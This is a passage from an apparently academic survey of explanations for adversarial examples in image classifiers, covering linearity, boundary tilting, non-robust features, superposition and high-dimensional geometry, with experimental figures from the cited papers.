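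These theorems apply less directly to trained networks. A random network hasn't learned any correct answers, so the theorems concern only the stability of its output. That output is also close to zero by chance, whereas training pushes the scores of correctly labelled images away from the boundary. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training preserves the near-linearity. In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They scaled the images to a norm of 28, which makes ‖x‖/√n equal to 1, and for most of 1,000 images they found a change of a few units that flipped the answer.

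### Linear classifiers that are hard to fool

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score w·x also grows with the number of coordinates n. If extra pixels and weights resemble the old ones, the score and the worst shift both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays the same. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier to separate 3s from 7s at each size. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took a change of norm 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

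This is right for enlarged images, whose new pixels mostly repeat the old ones. In the random-weight theorems, however, the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, so the terms of w·x largely cancel and the score grows only like √n, while the worst shift still grows like n. Whether more coordinates make a classifier more fragile therefore depends on how well its weights align with the images.

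Tanay and Griffin also built a classification problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel in the right half equal weight. The smallest change that brings an image to the classifier's boundary turns the right half grey, and a person couldn't tell which class that image belongs to either. This is a counterexample to Goodfellow and colleagues' general claim that linear behavior in high dimension is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. Linearity could still be the main cause in practice, because classes of real photographs rarely differ by anything as simple as the brightness of one half.

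### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that images hardly vary in some directions of the input space. A decision boundary can tilt along such a direction and come very close to the data while changing the labels of almost no real images.

Suppose x₁ is near −1 for one class and near 1 for the other, while x₂ is always within a few thousandths of 0. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 100x₂ then classify the data identically. But the point (1, 0) is 1 away from the boundary of the first score and only 0.01 away from the boundary of the second, because lowering x₂ by 0.01 cancels x₁. Tanay and Griffin calculated that when normally distributed data has a millionth as much variance in one direction as in the other, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels.

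They attributed the tilt to overfitting. With a strong penalty on large weights, their linear classifier for 3s and 7s stayed within about 4 degrees of the direction that joins the average 3 to the average 7. With a weak penalty, it deviated by about 83 degrees, mostly along directions of low variance, and its test error rose. The changes that made it misclassify images then looked like faint noise, as they do for deep networks. In an extreme case, they first rescaled the data to vary equally in every direction. The resulting classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ could flip its classifications.

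Tanay and Griffin only conjectured that deep networks fail for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued against overfitting as an explanation, because networks that overfit different training sets shouldn't make the same mistakes. That argument is weaker against tilting, since two halves of a dataset have nearly the same low-variance directions and could induce similar tilts. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures further that adversarial training removes the tilt.

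The tilting account differs from the linearity explanation more on the cause of adversarial examples than on their geometry. The score x₁ + 100x₂ is linear, and its stable radius is small because it is steep in x₂, a direction in which the data do not vary.

### Curvature near the data

Results from trained networks are harder to reconcile with the linearity explanation. If a network were linear near an image, one gradient step would reduce accuracy as much as many small ones. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) compared the two on a CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 4/255 in maximum norm. Accuracy was 38.0% after one step and 0.2% after twenty. After further training on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The more robust network was thus also closer to linear, the opposite of what we would expect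 if networks were vulnerable because they are too linear.

They explained this with a second-order approximation. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, ν its largest curvature, and c the rise in loss that changes the label. Over a distance r, the loss can rise by at most ‖g‖r + νr²/2, so the stable radius is at least the r at which this bound equals c. With ‖g‖ = c = 1, the bound equals c at r = 1 when the curvature is zero and at r = 0.5 when ν = 4. Curvature therefore lets the loss rise faster than the initial slope suggests. When they penalized curvature during training, accuracy under multi-step attacks of up to 8/255 rose from 0% to 36.3%, though accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%.

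A ReLU network is linear within each of its regions, so strictly speaking it has no curvature there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how much the gradient changes over a finite distance that can span many regions, which is the scale that matters to an attacker.

Other studies have also found curved boundaries. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) found that the boundary near CIFAR-10 images is almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, which are largely the same from image to image. An adversarial change kept 64% of its length when projected onto the space spanned by 200 of these shared directions, compared with 25% for random noise. Paiton and colleagues measured more curvature in the directions that lead to nearby errors than in random ones.

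The slope still accounts for much of the lost accuracy. A normally trained network of this type labels about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a single step at 4/255 causes roughly three-fifths of the accuracy loss that twenty steps cause, and curvature helps the attacker cause the rest.

### Smooth but steep

If the linearity explanation is broadly right, local generalization in the sense of Szegedy and colleagues holds around each correctly labelled image, because the scores have a finite K, but K is too large for it to hold over a useful distance. The linear classifier above, with K = 1,505, gives the same answer for changes of up to half a brightness step. For the answer to stay the same up to 8/255 with the same score, K would have to be at most 94, a sixteenth of its value.

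Some guarantees against catastrophe depend on a network's smoothness, as in Liaw and Plaut's model or in a familiarity check that uses learned features. These guarantees therefore require the network's Lipschitz constant K to be small, not just finite.

Networks do not have to be steep. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a linear classifier can't be flat around each training image and still give different images different scores, whereas a network with a hidden layer can represent such a function if it has enough units. Ordinary training does not push the network toward such a function.

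## Explanations from the features networks learn

In Tanay and Griffin's account, a classifier becomes steep in directions that carry no information about the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many steep directions do carry such information. Real images contain faint patterns that help predict the label, and ordinary training rewards a network for using them. A tiny change to an image can reverse one of these patterns and so change the network's answer.

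### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues consider a task with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data.

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is positive, so that f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label.
- A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive when an adversary changes every image in the most damaging way within a fixed limit. The quantity averaged is then the minimum of y·f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ.
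- A useful feature is non-robust if the adversary can make that average negative.

For example, suppose an image has only two values. The first, x₁, averages 1 or −1 depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 1. The second, x₂, averages 0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Used alone, x₁ predicts the label correctly 84% of the time and x₂ 98% of the time. After rescaling, the average of y·f(x) is 0.71 for x₁ and 0.89 for x₂. An adversary who can change either value by 0.2 lowers the first average to 0.57 and the second to −0.89. So x₁ is robust and x₂ is non-robust, although x₂ is the better predictor.

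If the two values vary independently, the most accurate classifier takes the sign of x₁ + 40x₂ and is right 98.7% of the time. Its stable radius is only 0.125 at the point (1, 0.1), the average image of one class. A classifier that used x₁ alone would have a stable radius of 1 there, but it would be wrong on 16% of images. The score x₁ + 40x₂ has the same form as Tanay and Griffin's x₁ + 100x₂, but here the large weight on x₂ improves accuracy.

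For normally distributed classes like these, Ilyas and colleagues traced the vulnerability to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The experimenter limits the Euclidean norm of each change, but the classifier's score depends on distance measured in standard deviations of the data, and a change of 0.125 in x₂ is 2.5 standard deviations. For a given total variance, an attack does the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction, because the two measures then agree.

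This account predicts that a network can be stable under the measure of similarity derived from the data but unstable under the one people use. Collecting more data or training more carefully would not remove this instability, since the weight on x₂ is correct. Adversarial training can reduce it by making the network rely less on x₂, which may lower accuracy.

### Training on images filtered for robust features

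The definitions don't show that real photographs contain non-robust features. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove such features from the CIFAR-10 training images:

1. They trained a network adversarially and recorded the values g(x) in its last hidden layer for each training image x.
2. For each x, they picked another training image at random and altered it by gradient descent until its hidden values were close to g(x).
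3. They gave the result the label of x.
4. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images.

The randomly picked image is unrelated to the label of x, so whatever remains of it should not help predict that label. Only the features that the adversarially trained network uses should still be useful. The control repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The limits in the table are Euclidean norms.

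| Training images | Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy, changes up to 0.25 | Accuracy, changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Filtered through the adversarially trained network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Filtered through an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

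Ordinary training on the changed images produced a partly robust network, so the training data partly affect robustness. But the new network was far less robust than the one that served as the filter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, and found about 19% accuracy at the 0.5 limit and 12% for changes of up to 4/255 in maximum norm.

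The gap is even wider for larger changes. In the replication reported in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured 2.0% accuracy at 8/255 for the network trained on filtered images and 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. They argue that the filtered-image network had relearned non-robust features, because a set of images doesn't determine which features a network will extract from it. When they used that network as a filter, the results mostly resembled the random starting images, as they do with an ordinary network. Filtering is therefore an unreliable way to make a network stable, even if the account behind it is right.

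### Training on "wrong" labels

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough for classifying ordinary images:

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network.
2. For each training image they chose a target label, either at random or by moving one place along the list of labels.
3. They changed the image by at most 0.5 in Euclidean norm so that the network gave it the target label, and they relabelled the image accordingly.
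4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

With shifted labels, every label looks wrong to a person, but the new network still labelled 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With random targets, it labelled 63.3% correctly. Guessing would score 10%. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the figures were 64.4% for shifted labels and 87.9% for random targets. Crawford and colleagues reproduced the CIFAR-10 results with somewhat lower accuracies, 33.4% and 62.0%.

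The version with random targets is weaker evidence. A random label is unrelated to an image's visible content, but a small push towards the target can slightly strengthen even robust features, and a new network can learn from them. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten robust features of the altered images, and it classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly. With shifted labels, the same method scored 6.81%, which is below chance.

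Shifted labels avoid this leak because the visible content consistently matches the wrong label. In CIFAR-10, every altered cat is labelled "deer". A network that learned from the visible animals would classify ordinary cats as deer and score close to zero. Instead, the new network often recognized ordinary deer, although no image labelled "deer" in its training set showed one. The tiny changes that made the first network classify images as deer must therefore contain patterns that also occur in photographs of deer.

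This suggests that some instability comes from correct generalization. The first network learned to associate a faint pattern with deer, and the pattern does help identify deer in new photographs. When someone adds the pattern to a picture of a cat, the network applies the same rule and classifies the picture as a deer. This counts as an error because people label the picture by the animal they see.

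If boundary tilting alone explained adversarial examples, the attack would move images only along directions that carry no information about the label. A new network trained on those images would learn to rely on those directions and gain no accuracy on ordinary images. The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature doesn't exclude boundary tilting, since Tanay and Griffin's score x₁ + 100x₂ is both useful and non-robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because any robust feature can be turned into a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is too broad and rely on the experiment to exclude such constructions.

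On this account, one altered image often fools several networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with shifted labels. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

### How foreign the patterns are

A feature that is non-robust, meaning a small change to the image can disturb it, may still respond to something people recognize, such as a cat's whiskers. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested this by combining the two experiments. They trained networks on adversarially altered images with shifted labels, then tested them on images filtered to keep only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should have been below chance, because the visible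 content had been paired with the wrong labels in training. Accuracy was between 22% and 25% on a nine-class ImageNet subset, where chance is 11%, but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. So at least some non-robust features overlap with patterns that people recognize, though this explains only part of the accuracy.

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides classification. They trained networks on images filtered to keep either robust or non-robust features, using three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches with ordinary images. Across these three methods and ordinary classification, the lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was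 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones.

Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between tasks. An attack on the image-matching objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack on the classification objective lowered it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of learning rather than real features.

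That conclusion depends on what "real" means. The filtered images keep only what a classification network used, and there is little reason to expect that to be enough to fill in missing patches. A pattern that predicts the labels of unseen photographs is a regularity of the data, even if it has no other use. The finding does suggest that a network's unstable directions depend on the task it learned, so two networks trained on the same photographs for different tasks may fail on different alterations.

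### Adversarial bugs

Some adversarial examples contain no useful features. To construct them, Nakkiran searched for changes that make one network give a chosen wrong answer while ten similar networks keep the right one. With changes of up to 8/255 in maximum norm, the attack fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. For a standard attack, the rates were 99.6% and 52.1%.

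Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels, allowing image changes of up to 2.5 in Euclidean norm. A network trained on the standard adversarial examples labelled 33.2% of ordinary test images correctly. One trained on the new kind labelled only 2.8% correctly and gave 70.8% the shifted label, as we would expect if it had learned from the visible objects.

These errors can occur even when the data have no fragile directions. Another of Nakkiran's experiments used images that were entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes to these images of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. A deep network was still robust after one pass through the training data, but once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image.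 To fit the wrong labels, it had to give different answers to almost identical images, which requires a large Lipschitz constant K.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. The proportion that do therefore has to be measured. Crawford and colleagues define an adversarial bug as an adversarial example that does not add or remove features of the data. To detect bugs, they trained four more networks from different random starting points and measured how much the networks' combined output changed when each image was altered. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes involved. A value near 0 means the alteration affects only the attacked network, and a value near 1 means the other networks' output changes as if the image now belonged to the other class.

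The table gives their results for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The last column is the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.1.

| Largest change (maximum norm) | Accuracy under attack | Share of likely bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The cutoff matters, since only 23.1% of the successful attacks at 1/255 have a value below 0.01. Crawford and colleagues see the two kinds as ends of a continuous range. The trend agrees with the split-data experiment of Szegedy and colleagues, in which the smallest changes rarely fooled a second network but enlarged ones often did.

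The low share at 8/255 means that a standard attack with that much room mostly changes features. Bugs still exist at that distance, where Nakkiran found them for nearly every image. The stable radius depends on the nearest error of either kind, and the errors found within 1/255 are mostly near the bug end of the range. The measure can also count a shared defect as a feature, since all five networks learned from the same training images.

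Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to altered images, standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of those built by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label. A training method that favours solutions where small changes to the network's weights hardly raise the loss cut the share of likely bugs at a perturbation size of 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It didn't make the features more robust, since the average change needed to alter them stayed at 0.38 in Euclidean norm, compared with 1.61 under adversarial training.

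If a network's instability comes from bugs, it is a defect of that particular trained model. Another network trained on the same data will usually be right where the first is wrong, and better training could remove many of the errors. The distinction between bugs and non-robust features matters for Plaut and colleagues' agent when its default learner and its familiarity check are both networks. A separately trained check would probably not share the learner's bugs, but it might well react to the same non-robust features.

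### Superposition and interference

A third account concerns how a network stores its features. Suppose a hidden layer has m units and represents n features, each as a direction vᵢ of length 1 in m-dimensional space. If feature i has the value aᵢ, the layer's state is h = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ. At most m directions can be perpendicular to one another, so if n is greater than m, some directions overlap. The features are then in superposition.

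Later layers can read feature j by computing vⱼ·h. The result is aⱼ plus interference, which is the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other features. Interference is usually small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the signs so that their contributions add up, as in the linear account.

If n feature directions are spread evenly over m dimensions, the squared overlaps of any one direction with all n, including itself, add up to n/m. A change of norm ε in the feature values can therefore shift the reading of feature j by up to ε√(n/m), compared with ε when all directions are perpendicular. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the reading is about 2.2 times as sensitive. In this case, the instability comes from compression and should decrease if the network has more dimensions or stores fewer features.

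Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each feature is rarely active, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features occur. They trained 30 networks and attacked them with input changes of 10% of the average input norm. Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, except for a dip where features were arranged in opposite pairs.

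Changing how often features occur also changes the data, which complicates the comparison, so Gorton and Lewis also trained networks adversarially on the same data. These networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one. In these small networks, then, superposition and robustness affect each other.

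The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet-18, covers only the second direction, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in such a network. Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct a layer's state from a few of the many features they have learned. The reconstruction was more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Reconstruction might also improve for other reasons, such as the states of a robust network varying along fewer directions. They also found that a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the account predicts.

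In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used an artificial task in which the true label can be recalculated after every attack. Each input lists evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. From the directions the network learned, they calculated which change would best move an input from one class to another. The attacks found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction.

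With a two-dimensional layer, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, no attack succeeded in 1,000 attempts at any size tested. Interference can also explain why attacks carry over between networks. Only 5% carried over when the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated and each network arranged its directions differently, compared with 98% when strong correlations forced similar arrangements.

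These experiments show that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples in a simple network. To test real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers to classify CIFAR-10 images, with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16.

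But widening the layer hardly made the networks more robust. Under changes of up to 2/255, accuracy was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Interference in the last layer thus influences the direction of an attack, but removing most of it leaves the network about as vulnerable as before. The earlier layers of these networks may still store features in superposition, and the experiment did not control how much.

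## Whether high dimension makes instability unavoidable

In a space with thousands of dimensions, most points of a large region lie close to its edge. Some theorists have argued that every classifier of high-dimensional data must therefore have adversarial examples. If this were true of images, no training method could give a network a useful stable radius or the guarantees that need a small Lipschitz constant K.

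### Concentration of measure

The argument rests on a geometric fact called concentration of measure. If a point is chosen at random on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of its coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of only about 1/√n, or 0.045 when n = 500. In 500 dimensions, 99% of the sphere's surface lies within a height of 0.115 of the equator, whichever direction is called north, compared with only 11.5% in three dimensions.

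Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, and the errors form a cap around the north pole. The cap must then reach down to a height of 2.33/√500, or about 0.104, above the equator. Nearly all points lie close to the equator, so a typical point is only about 0.1 from an error, although two random points are usually about 1.41 apart. Errors of any other shape with the same total area would be at least as close on average, by an isoperimetric inequality (a theorem about how compact a region of a given size can be).

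In general, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about z/√n, where the error rate is the probability that a normally distributed variable lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. Since z grows slowly as errors become rarer, doubling the distance from 0.104 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about two in a million.

### The concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, derived this bound and tested it on an artificial task. A network has to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. After training on 50 million points, a ReLU network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search along the surface of the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18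 from random points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

They also measured networks of three designs during training, while errors were still frequent enough to count. The average distances to the nearest error were close to the maximum the bound allows, so on this task only greater accuracy could move the errors much farther away.

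But the bound allows an error rate of zero. A classifier that compares the length of x with 1.15 solves the task perfectly and has a stable radius of 0.15 at every point of both spheres. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with squared units, which can represent this rule. With 50 million training points, it learned a boundary with no errors on either sphere. With one million, it made no errors on 20 million test points, yet more than half of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were outside the range that a perfect classifier needs. When they started training from a perfect solution, they could find errors again after 1,000 steps, because training lowered the average loss but made the worst case worse. So even on the spheres, the errors come from limited data and the training objective, and geometry only ensures that they are close to most points.

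### Images in a cube

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube rather than the surface of a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar theorem for this case. Let U be the highest probability density of a class, where an even spread over the cube has density 1, and take any classifier that assigns the class's label to at most half of the cube. With a probability of at least

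1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

a random image from the class is either misclassified or within a Euclidean distance ε of an input that gets a different label. For an evenly spread class and ε = 1, this probability is 99.97%. Two random points in a cube of 3,072 dimensions are about 22.6 apart, so a distance of 1 is tiny.

The theorem covers every way of dividing the cube into labels, including the correct one. If its assumptions held for photographs of cats, nearly every cat photograph would be within a distance of 1 of an image that people would not call a cat. Adversarial examples, however, keep their correct label. If no change within some radius alters the correct labels, the correct labelling is itself a classifier that is stable to that radius, so no theorem can prove that every classifier is unstable within it.

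Real images violate the assumption that U is moderate. At ε = 1.7, the average distance at which the MNIST networks of 2013 failed, the theorem gives no guarantee once U exceeds about 800 million. U is already larger than this for a class spread evenly over a cube in which each of the 784 pixels uses 97% of its range. Real digits are far more concentrated, because neighboring pixels are strongly correlated.

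If the images lie on a lower-dimensional surface, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the surface with slight noise before applying the theorem, but the theorem then gives a guarantee only for large changes. If 100 pixels are always black and the noise spreads each over a tenth of its range, U is at least 10¹⁰⁰, and the theorem guarantees nothing for any ε below 6, which is more than twice the distance between the closest 4 and 9 in MNIST. The theorem is weaker still in maximum norm, where it gives no guarantee at the usual limit of 8/255 even for an evenly spread class.

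Shafahi and colleagues also proved that the number of dimensions does not by itself determine how robust a classifier can be. If each MNIST pixel is replaced with a b × b block, the distance at which every classifier must fail and the norm of the images both grow by exactly a factor of b. Tanay and Griffin had measured the same scaling for linear classifiers. How widely a class is spread seems to matter more. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have about as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 photographs, yet networks were much easier to fool on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", since every dataset has some limit on robustness and nobody knows the exact distribution of natural images.

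Gilmer and colleagues showed that the geometry of MNIST would allow errors to be about five times as far from the digits as those of an ordinary convolutional network. They constructed a region that contains 1% of the digits and lies an average distance of 6.59 from them. The network had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were at an average distance of 1.3.

### The distance between real classes

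A more direct test is to measure the distance between images with different labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) did this in maximum norm for four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, including SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label | Usual limit on changes |
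|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The figures exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. In every dataset, the smallest distance between differently labelled images is at least three times the usual perturbation limit, so their neighborhoods do not overlap.

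Yang and colleagues used this separation to construct a classifier that is both accurate and stable. The construction assumes that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. The classifier gives each class a score equal to the distance from the input x to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. For an image that belongs to a class, that class's score is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Each score is Lipschitz with constant 1/r, so a change of size r can raise the first score by at most 1 and lower the others by at most 1, and no other class can score lower than the correct one. The stable radius is therefore at least r, which for CIFAR-10 would be 0.106.

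The construction needs every possible member of each class, but a learner has only a sample. Even when the classes are well separated, images of the same class may be far apart, so a new photograph of a cat may be closer to a stored dog than to any stored cat. Yang and colleagues therefore proved that a good classifier exists, but didn't show how to find it. They blame current training methods, because the three most robust ones they tested did much better on training images than on test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and emphasizes the amount of training data.

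### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network may have too few parameters to be stable. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that fitting noisy data smoothly takes far more parameters than just fitting them. If a model with p parameters fits N training examples in n dimensions with error below the level of the label noise, its Lipschitz constant is at least √(Nn/p), up to constant and logarithmic factors.

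The proof considers random labels, each 1 or −1, and one fixed function with a small K. By concentration of measure, such a function is nearly constant over most of the data, so it can't take the value 1 on many inputs and −1 on many others. Its chance of fitting all N labels is at most about exp(−Nn/K²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about Nn/K², which rearranges to the law.

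MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 values each. If the typical distance between inputs is scaled to about 1, a model with 60,000 parameters would need a K of about 28, and bringing K down to 1 would take about 47 million parameters. Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 directions for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. Allowing for such effects, they speculate that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time.

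The law requires noisy labels, weights of limited size, and data that are concentrated in the required sense or are a mixture of such groups. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the last condition and finds that a number of parameters proportional to N may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the remaining lower bound on K for arbitrary data as order N^(1/n). For MNIST, N^(1/n) is only 1.014, so this bound hardly restricts the network.

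A small K alone would not ensure robust accuracy on new images either. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two as an open problem, and More and colleagues address part of it. They consider a smooth function that has fitted the noise in its training labels. Its error stays low on slightly altered training inputs, but its error on new inputs can't fall below the noise level. They prove that the gap between the two errors is at least σ² − (√e + Kρ)², where σ² is the noise level (not the σ of σ-smooth inputs), e is the training error and ρ is the size of the alterations.

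### What gradient descent prefers

The law also sets only a minimum for K, so a network large enough for a smooth solution may still learn a steep one. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on examples that have length √n and are almost perpendicular to one another.

Suppose one class has 100 perpendicular examples of length 28 in 784 dimensions, and the network must output 1 on each. The network can use a separate hidden unit for each example, with a weight vector of length 1/28. An example must then move a distance of 28 before its output falls to 0. Alternatively, the network can use one hidden unit for all the examples, with a weight vector proportional to their sum. That vector has length 10/28, so moving an example a distance of 2.8 is enough to bring its output to 0.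 If the output weights are balanced against the hidden ones, the shared unit uses a tenth as much total weight as the 100 separate units.

Once a network of this kind classifies all its training data correctly, further gradient descent with very small steps drives it towards solutions that satisfy the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that separate the data by a fixed margin. Vardi and colleagues proved that every such solution is unstable, however wide the network is. Adding or subtracting a single vector, computed from the training data alone, flips the network's answer on every training example. This would also explain why the same alteration works on different networks. The proof requires either fewer examples than dimensions or a limit on how many examples lie exactly at the margin, though in experiments the same vector worked on much larger datasets.

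*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) extended the argument to data in k clusters, each with its own centre. Gradient descent from small initial weights makes each hidden unit respond to an average of cluster centres, which gives a stable radius of order √(n/k), although √n is possible. If each training point is labelled with its cluster and not just its class, the same kind of network learns the centres separately and reaches √n. The geometry of the data is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the labels.

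The bias is not universal. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, cite a proof by Min and Vidal that a different kind of unit leads to robust solutions on clustered data. They studied a network with two ReLU units, trained on two points, at −1 and 1. Gradient descent approaches the best boundary, at 0, but the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only like 1/ln(t) after t steps. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

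Other evidence suggests that ordinary training favours smoothness. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and the noise pushes it away from solutions where the loss is sensitive to the weights. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, linked sensitivity to the weights with sensitivity to the input. The first layer multiplies weights by inputs, so if changing those weights has little effect on a network's output, changing the input also has little effect, provided the weights are not too large and the inputs not too small. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the two sensitivities were strongly correlated across trained networks, and larger steps and smaller batches lowered both.

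These results are compatible with adversarial examples. Ma and Ying bound the average slope at the training images and, under further assumptions, near them. They show that some training settings produce smoother networks than others, which is much weaker than showing that a network is stable within a radius large enough for the task. The bound also grows with the first layer's weights.

Smoothness near the data is a more useful goal than smoothness everywhere. *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber et al., 2020) compared two ways of making a small network smooth. Limiting every layer's Lipschitz constant to 1 severely reduced accuracy, while penalizing steep slopes only around the training data did not.

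### Errors off the manifold

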